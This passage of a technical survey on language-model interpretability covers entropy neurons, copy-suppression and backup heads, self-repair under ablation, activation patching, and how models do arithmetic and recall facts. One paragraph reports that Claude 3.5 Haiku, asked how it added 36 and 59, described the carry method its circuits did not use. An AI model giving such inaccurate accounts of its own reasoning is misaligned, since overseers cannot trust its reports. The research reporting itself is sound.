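Entropy neurons may not be entirely neutral between tokens either. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by its opening words, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether each model repeated the false answer, gave the one it had learned in training, or said something else. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 2.5% of the "something else" answers into copies of the false one, compared with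 0.3% for random neurons. It did the same to 0.4% of the answers learned in training, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token has the highest logit, so the neurons must also shift some tokens relative to others. The shift is small, and it gives little support to the idea that these neurons control whether a model uses what it has learned or what it has just read.

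### Why a model would work against its own prediction

Wang and colleagues suggested that negative name movers might help the model "hedge". Language models learn by minimising loss, which for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Confident mistakes increase this loss greatly, while extra confidence in a right answer reduces it only a little.

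Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copying gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01. A suppressing head lowers the copied token's logit by 1.5, which reduces its probability to 0.957. If the copied token is right, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 4.61 to 3.14. The head lowers the average loss if the copied token is wrong more than about 2.3% of the time.

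Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small follows this pattern on web text. It slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where the model is confidently wrong, for example when the model gives "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes". This is good evidence that the neuron improves *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. But entropy neurons do not explain all differences in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, even though their confidence changes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) finds that losing these neurons does not fully explain why versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm are overconfident.

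The case for calibration is weaker for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues found that the head raises entropy and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the reverse. But any head that lowers the score of a leading token would tend to have these effects, whatever the reason it formed. They list two other possible reasons:

- **Over-copying.** Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared in it before. Early heads may learn to copy them too readily, and later heads may learn to correct the cases where copying fails.
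- **Shared matrices.** A model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding has a built-in tendency to predict the current token again, and negative heads could counteract it. Negative heads also appear in models with two separate matrices, so this cannot be the only reason, although the strongest ones that the researchers found were in models with a shared matrix.

Head 10.7 hardly suppresses words such as "of" and "the". This seems to favour the over-copying explanation, because seeing "the" once does not make it more likely later, so there would be little copying to correct. But these words also have unusually small unembedding vectors, and McDougall and colleagues point out that this makes the observation compatible with all three explanations. They also note that a head may form for one reason and later lower the loss mainly in another way, and they proposed checking during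 training whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying.

*Copying Before Suppression* provides some evidence that suppression heads correct errors caused by copying heads. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia 160M preferred the right name in only 31.7% of IOI prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was falling. Heads that copied the repeated name were already pushing the model toward the wrong answer. The head that suppresses that name in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention at this point, but 85% a thousand steps later. When the researchers moved the finished head's weights into the early model, the model's average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the improvement it made by the end of training. The corresponding figures for two larger Pythia models were 68% and 41%.

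Copying therefore appeared before suppression, as the over-copying explanation predicts. The study does not establish why. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. The head in this study also lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right one, so the result does not explain why the negative name movers formed.

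*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) finds a copy-suppressing head in small transformers trained to sort lists. The head works in parallel with the copying head and cannot read its output, so it is unlikely to be correcting that head's mistakes. It slightly adjusts the copying head's predictions, which fits better with calibrating them. These models are far simpler than a language model, but they show that copy suppression can develop without an earlier mistake to correct.

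### A head that is harmful on one task

Head 10.7 lowers the average loss on web text, but it looks harmful when studied only on IOI, where it lowers the score of the right answer and removing its effect improves the model's performance.

The two results are compatible because the name that the movers copy most strongly in the IOI prompts is usually the right one, so suppressing it almost always makes the prediction worse. Ordinary text also contains many sentences like the one about love and war, where the copied word is wrong and suppressing it helps. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words in both settings, whether or not they are right, so "suppresses copied answers" describes it better than "suppresses wrong answers".

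McDougall and colleagues found that even on web text, head 10.7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. Half of its total reduction in loss comes from the 5% of predictions it affects most. Nearly all the heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers directly raise the loss on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 do so on the majority, yet they too are useful on average. A negative effect on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component is a mistake, and a circuit search that keeps only components that raise the right answer's score will miss heads such as 10.7.

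### Suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their direct effect on the logits was much smaller than in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the Llama-2 models' heads did not divide into positive and negative heads. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour over more of them.

Later studies of other tasks also describe suppression as shared by many components. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, where a model has to avoid repeating itself. Attention lowers the scores of answers the model has already given, and most heads contribute moderately both to this and to raising the scores of new answers. Some of this suppression resembles copy suppression because it acts on words already in the text, but here the suppressed answers are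 correct ones that the model has already given.

Suppression seems to play a secondary role in negation. A model could handle "not in Europe" by first finding the answer "Europe" and then lowering its score. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention outputs in the middle layers lowered the scores of related words such as "Europeans" in more than 30% of examples. More often, the same layers raised the scores of words that fit the negated description, so the model mainly builds the new answer directly.

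## Backup components and self-repair

Removing one component can change what the others do. Wang and colleagues saw this when they checked whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They knocked out the three they had found, and the logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those three knocked out, other heads that had barely affected the logits before now contributed most. They set aside the heads that already had another role in the circuit, kept the eight whose effect was above 2%, and called them *backup name mover heads*.

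In the intact model, four of these eight heads attend and copy much as name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe the choice of eight as arbitrary and report that a different choice hardly changed the circuit's behaviour.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated this knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found a somewhat larger drop of 0.28 from a logit difference of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If the heads contributed independently, the ratio would be close to 1.

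### Redundancy, backup and correction

A behaviour can survive the loss of a component for three reasons:

- **Parallel redundancy:** several components always contribute, so some support for the answer remains when one is gone. The three name movers all copy "Mary" in an ordinary run.
- **Backup:** a component contributes little or nothing until another is removed, and then takes over its job.
- **Correction:** a later component normally pushes against the answer, and pushes less once the answer is weaker. Copy-suppressing heads do this, because they act only on words that the model already predicts.

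To tell these apart, researchers compare a later component's contribution before and after the ablation. A redundant component's contribution stays the same, a backup's rises from about zero, and a correcting component's rises from below zero towards zero. The term *self-repair* usually covers backup and correction, in which the remaining components change their output.

### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

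The *direct effect* of ablating a component is the change in the output if every other component kept the output it had in the ordinary run. If the replacement carries no information about the answer, this is simply the component's own contribution with the sign reversed. The *total effect* is the change that actually happens when later components respond. *Compensation* is the difference:

compensation = total effect − direct effect

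Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a logit difference of 3.0 and that one head contributes 2.0 of it directly. Without compensation, ablating the head would leave 1.0. Instead, the result is 2.4:

| Source | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A backup head | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A suppressing head | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| All other components | 1.8 | 1.8 |
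| Rescaling before the unembedding | | 0.2 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.0** | **2.4** |

The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so compensation is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the head's contribution. The backup head supplies 0.7 of this, the weaker suppression 0.5 and the rescaling 0.2. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would estimate the head's contribution at 0.6, although it contributes 2.0 in the intact model.

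Compensation can also be negative. Removing a helpful head sometimes hurts performance by more than the head's direct effect, because later components do worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this "downstream breakage" and do not count it as self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation outside IOI in *The Hydra Effect* by ablating whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Their 1,209 prompts each combined a subject with a relation, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements. They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely next token and calculated each layer's direct contribution to it, with and without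 the ablation.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. If later layers had merely lost useful input, the total effect would have been at least as large. In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical creature whose heads grew back when cut off. Many late MLP blocks also compensated by lowering the leading token's score less than they had before the ablation.

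Across all prompts, compensation in the middle layers was roughly proportional to the direct effect and restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, and MLP blocks did nearly all of it after ablations at layer 23. Compensation was incomplete on average when the researchers ablated any attention layer past layer 13.

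### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on general text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. For Pythia 1B they used a million tokens from the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. Most heads contribute substantially to only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest.

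In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and, for a single head, between tokens. Sometimes later components restored almost nothing. In other cases they restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, such as 20.14 in Pythia 410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit.

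The 70% from Chinchilla is therefore an average for one kind of prompt and ablation, and it should not be used to correct ablation results for other heads. Rushing and Nanda also measured only direct effects on the next token, so they could not tell whether later components repair a head's other functions, such as passing information to a later head.

### How the repair happens

**Rescaling.** The divisor in the final LayerNorm (in Llama, the similar RMSNorm) is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions, so removing one often shortens their sum. The divisor then shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. This is the reverse of how entropy neurons work. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a token's logit when a head in the last layer is ablated and nothing comes after it except this rescaling:

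Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the lost 0.5, although no component has changed what it writes.

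For one head in Pythia 160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. This rose to 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as only a rough indication. They had to cap each token's share at 0 and 100% because the uncapped values were too extreme to average, and they note that the average may partly reflect rescaling restoring more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

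Apparent self-repair can come from MLP neurons that stop erasing an earlier head's output. A neuron erases that output if it normally lowers the logit of a token the head promotes. If the head adds 1 to the logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net effect is 0.3. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference looks like repair.

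Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP block. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama 7B, the most helpful of the block's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. They could not give one figure for these neurons' share of the repair, because roughly 40% of the neurons in the block changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the repair from the top few can add up to more than the block's total. The neurons involved also vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

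**Suppressing heads.** On IOI, Wang and colleagues found that the negative name movers worked less strongly against "Mary" once the name movers were removed. Copy suppression predicts this, but head 10.7 even began to favour "Mary" slightly over "John". Having less to suppress could only reduce the head's effect to zero, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The head may have started to lower "John" more than "Mary", but Wang and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism or measure how much of the recovery came from the negative heads.

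### Is the repair there before the damage?

An ablation compares a model only with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from a component that always responds in proportion to an earlier one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the signal in steps.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the two answers. The researchers moved these "core" neurons gradually from their normal value on a statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

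E = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a signal halfway between the two statements, and −1 for the fully reversed signal. The slope γ is negative if the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and "own" is the component's contribution when the core provides no information about the answer.

Of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. A component that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line that suddenly rises.

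Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a response that was present all along and that ablation merely reveals. This explains correction well, but it doesn't rule out backups. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the ordinary run (1 − 1 = 0) and 1 when the signal is gone, which is how a backup behaves. Because its response is a straight line, such a head needs no mechanism for detecting failure.

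The study covers only one true-or-false task besides IOI, and the researchers chose its 81 components because their weights favour or disfavour words related to truth, so they are not a random sample. Its figure for rescaling, at most 4.5% of the repair the researchers checked, is also hard to compare with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does. They also measured a margin between answers, and because rescaling multiplies all logits alike, it changes a margin of 3 much less than it changes a single logit of 15.

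### Robustness or by-product

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout. But McGrath and colleagues also found the Hydra effect in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout would show whether it does.

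McGrath and colleagues suggest another possible benefit of robustness. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network that can compensate for the damage would do better. They call this conjecture, but it would explain why a model uses parameters to guard against a kind of damage that never occurs when people use it.

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but changed their minds after finding that some of the repair comes from rescaling, which follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. They propose that much of the rest could be a side effect of how models build up predictions. Under this *iterative inference hypothesis*, the residual stream holds a draft answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes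 that head, a later head does the job, as it normally would whenever the signal is absent.

Three observations fit this account:

- On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names while the model is intact. They are therefore "backups" only in the IOI sentences.
- When researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names.
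- Adding a head's output back into its own input changed some heads' contributions. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the more output the researchers added, the less the head contributed.

There are also exceptions. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads belong to a specialised chain of steps, which is also hard to describe as many layers improving one draft.

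Evidence from undamaged models supports the by-product account of correction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

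This reversal by the next layer happens on nearly every token of ordinary text, so the models did not develop it as a response to ablation. In OLMo 7B, it was missing 5% of the way through training and had appeared in the middle layers by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models to dropout. But GPT-2 has backup name movers, so the reversal cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

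These results suggest that self-repair is more likely a by-product than an evolved defence, since rescaling and correction both follow from things that models do anyway. The case is weaker for backup heads, because researchers have studied their normal role closely in only a few examples.

### What self-repair does to tests of necessity

Self-repair can make an important component look dispensable when researchers ablate it to test whether it is necessary. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may even be more likely to look dispensable, since they are the ones that later layers compensate for.

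Rushing and Nanda worry more about self-repair when measuring a component's importance than when finding circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether a component belongs, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they remain detectable after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. For more reliable measurements, they recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation divisor fixed, or using path patching to isolate the direct route.

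Tests that keep only the circuit can also fail to show that backup heads are missing from it. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller IOI circuit without backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit, so it looks better on faithfulness alone. Only the completeness test revealed the missing heads. When the same components were removed from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model's performance held up much better.

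### Removing parts and restoring parts

The two directions of activation patching can identify different components, even without self-repair. *Noising* copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and *denoising* does the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the difference using an example with three components, where A and B feed into C, and only C directly affects the output.

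| Arrangement | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | Breaks the output | Does nothing, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | Does nothing, because B still works | Restores the output |

In an AND arrangement, component C needs both A and B, while in an OR arrangement it needs only one of them. Noising finds all three components in an AND arrangement but only C in an OR arrangement, and denoising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which A and B each contribute part of the result, and proves that both methods recover it completely. It also shows that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR arrangement, so there can be more than one such circuit.

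Most automated searches work by removing components, so they have trouble with OR arrangements. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if neither does. None of the three search methods they tested, including ACDC, identified both heads. A search that deletes connections one at a time can remove either head without harm, but it must then keep the other.

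A dormant backup is harder to find than either input of an OR arrangement. Removing it from a clean run does nothing because it isn't contributing. Restoring its clean output to a corrupted run does nothing either, because it produced that output while the main heads were active. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

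Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of heads, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They removed the three name movers and used the method to search GPT-2 small's other 141 heads for the eight known backups. It scored 0.941, where 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

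To test whether the result was specific to the name movers, the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and the average score was 0.40. They also added the heads that the method selected to a version of the IOI circuit without its backups, which cut that circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

The high score for finding the eight backups is not fully independent evidence for the method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified them by removing the same three name movers. The tests on other models are a better check of whether the method generalises. On all eight models outside the GPT-2 family, circuits completed with the heads it chose did better than circuits completed with the same number of random heads. The researcher must still choose which heads to remove first, so the method can fill gaps in a known circuit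 but cannot find one from scratch.

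## Many rough heuristics in place of one algorithm

Backup heads can stand in for one another because they do the same job. In other circuits, researchers have found components that do different jobs, none of which is enough to give the right answer alone. A *heuristic ensemble* is a group of components that each apply a narrow rule, such as "if both numbers are even, raise the scores of even answers", and whose outputs, added together, produce the right answer. The rival explanation is that the model uses a single algorithm, a fixed series of steps that works for every input, like the column addition taught in school.

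*Summing Up the Facts* illustrates the idea with an imaginary model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". The numbers 8 and 9 each get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "no". Neither part can do the task alone, but the total gives the right answer for every number. An ensemble of such rules makes mistakes only if the rules miss some cases or change the score too little.

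The two explanations predict different things about a model:

| | Heuristic ensemble | Single algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Scattered over inputs where the rules give the right answer too little support | Rare, or concentrated on inputs that need a faulty step, such as carrying |
| Ablating one part | Moderate damage, mainly on inputs that its rule covers | Heavy damage on every input that needs the step |
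| Unseen inputs | Right only if existing rules happen to cover them | Right whenever the input has the expected form |

In practice, the contrast between many heuristics and one algorithm is less sharp. A model can run an exact algorithm on imprecise numbers and make scattered errors, and self-repair can hide the damage an ablation causes.

### Arithmetic in general-purpose models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested the ensemble explanation on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short problems using the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final token, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

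The researchers then patched single neurons in these MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. To find out what each one does, they compared it with a list of possible rules:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. Multiply each activation by the amount that the neuron's output favours the right answer for that pair.
3. Take the pairs with the highest values and compare them with the pairs that a rule covers, such as all subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
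4. If the overlap is above 60%, count the neuron as implementing the rule.

This procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as the first number being even. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158.

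Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons' activation patterns, and they acknowledge that it reflects what people find easy to recognise. The ablations therefore matter more than the 91%. For each rule, they set all of its neurons to zero and tested 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy generally fell more on the covered problems, but the average drop was only 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95%. A partial drop is expected if the rules work as an ensemble, since several other rules also support each answer. Some neurons also responded to only some of the problems their rule should cover.

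In a second test, the researchers ablated, for each problem, the neurons whose rules applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier points in its training.

The errors fit the ensemble account less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons, but they should have had fewer if the model failed because too few rules applied. The neurons gave the correct number less total support on the problems the model got wrong, which suggests that weak rules are a bigger problem than missing rules, but the difference was small.

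The study used only numbers that are single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B), so it does not test the prediction about unseen inputs. Nikankin and colleagues also note that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently, because column addition needs separate digits. A transformer can learn a more reliable method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a model built specifically for addition that is right 99.9999% of the time. The model has a separate circuit for each special case that the researchers identified, and these circuits share intermediate results.

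### Factual recall as a sum

The circuit for recalling facts also adds up partial answers, but its parts are broader than a neuron that responds to one range of numbers. *Summing Up the Facts* calls this the *additive motif* and defines it by three conditions:

- Several components each raise the right answer's score directly.
- They differ clearly in which other words they favour.
- The right answer gains from all of them, even if no single component ranks it first.

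The study's main example is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words related to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from "country" and raise the scores of countries in general, as do the MLP blocks at the final token. The following scores are invented:

| Next word | Part that favours things Italian | Part that favours countries | Sum |
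|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rome | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spain | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| France | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The Italian part alone would score Rome highest, and the country part alone would score Spain highest. Only Italy gets a high score from both. If these were the only four words, softmax would give Italy a probability of 34% from the Italian part, 30% from the country part and 66% from the sum. Doubling every score would raise the 66% to 91%. The study suggests that this is why a model can still do well while giving some support to wrong answers, provided the right one is far enough ahead. Adding up several shallow circuits may also be easier to learn than a long chain of steps.

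The heads that read from the subject do so whatever the question is. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still substantially raises the score of "basketball". This would be unnecessary in a procedure that first looked up the relation and then fetched the matching fact. The heads that read from the relation hardly depend on the subject. Patching the most important of them did not reduce performance on average.

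The researchers wrote a small dataset by hand and used only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next words. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In larger models, the heads that read from the relation may depend more on the subject, but this result is preliminary.

*Summing Up the Facts* also shows how a logit difference can hide part of the mechanism in other case studies. A logit difference between two countries would cancel nearly all of the country part, which in the table contributes 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 to the difference between Italy and Spain. The logit difference in IOI likewise leaves out how GPT-2 small works out that the next word should be a name.

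The study partly explains the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot say that B is A. The circuit for a fact starts from the subject and extracts the attribute, so strengthening it does not help the model answer a question that starts from the attribute. An ensemble of one-way rules would fail on such unseen questions. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect.

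### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a single addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. They used an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. A *feature* is a direction in the model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that responds to one recognisable concept. The graph for "36 + 59" has two main paths:

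- **Rough magnitude.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for adding something that ends in 9. This leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which in turn activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

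The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Neither path alone gives the answer, because many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Together they identify 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

The model does not need an explicit carry, because the rough path already places the sum in the nineties. The rough path's estimate can be off by almost five without changing the result, since numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 89 is closer to 85 than to 95, so it would be too low. If the model does combine the paths this way, some of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten.

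When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had learned to write such explanations from text, separately from learning to add.

The last-digit feature responds only to particular numbers, but it does so in many contexts, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one case the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again requires adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same rule for addition in different contexts and has not just memorised the answer to "36 + 59".

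### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models that Nikankin and colleagues used. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accurate.

They began with how a model represents a number. In GPT-J, the residual stream after the first layer changes partly in a straight line as the number grows, and partly in cycles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described each number a by nine values:

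B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each period T, the cosine and sine give a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the full shape a generalised helix. They added the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To add two numbers, the model would turn each clock hand by both amounts. On the clock with a period of 10, 36 sits at 6 tenths of a turn (216°) and 59 at 9 tenths (324°). Together these make 540°, or one and a half turns, so the hand stops at 180°, which is the position of 5. The model can calculate this position without knowing the angles, because

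cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The cosine of the sum of 216° and 324° is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180°. The clock with a period of 100 gives 36 + 59 = 95 hundredths of a turn. Earlier researchers had found this procedure, called the *Clock algorithm*, in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector. A vector that kept only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order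 had no such effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not by itself explain the result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum at the final token. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

The helix is strong evidence that these models represent numbers in an orderly way, but the evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the cosines and sines, and they acknowledge that the algorithm might be one method in an ensemble. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had less causal effect than in the other two models. The helix also did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, including integer division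 and multiplying by 1.5.

The helix and the heuristics partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with the helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron whose input has a period of 2 will respond to even numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would count it as a rule about even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard these periodic signals as one part of a larger mechanism and think some of the heuristics rely on them.

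The accounts differ on how the model gets from the numbers to the answer. An ensemble of heuristics can support the answer directly, without representing the sum, whereas the Clock algorithm needs a helix for the sum that later layers read. The patching results suggest that such a helix exists, at least in GPT-J. They do not show how the model builds it, and blocks 14 to 18 might build it with many narrow rules.

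### Heuristics in the model or in the tool

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains lookup-table features and no helix, possibly because of the method. *Circuit Tracing* introduced an approach that replaces the MLP blocks with a *transcoder*, which is trained to imitate them using interpretable features. (Each feature in a *cross-layer* transcoder reads the input to one block and helps predict the output of that block and all later ones.) Training penalises the transcoder for inaccuracy and for having many features active at once.

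A sparsity penalty can split a circular representation into separate features. Two coordinates are enough to place the ten possible last digits on a circle, but every digit activates at least one coordinate and most activate both. Ten separate features, one per digit, hold the same information with only one active at a time, but they don't show that 9 is next to 0. For pairs of digits, the same penalty can produce one feature for "6 plus 9" and another for "9 plus 9".

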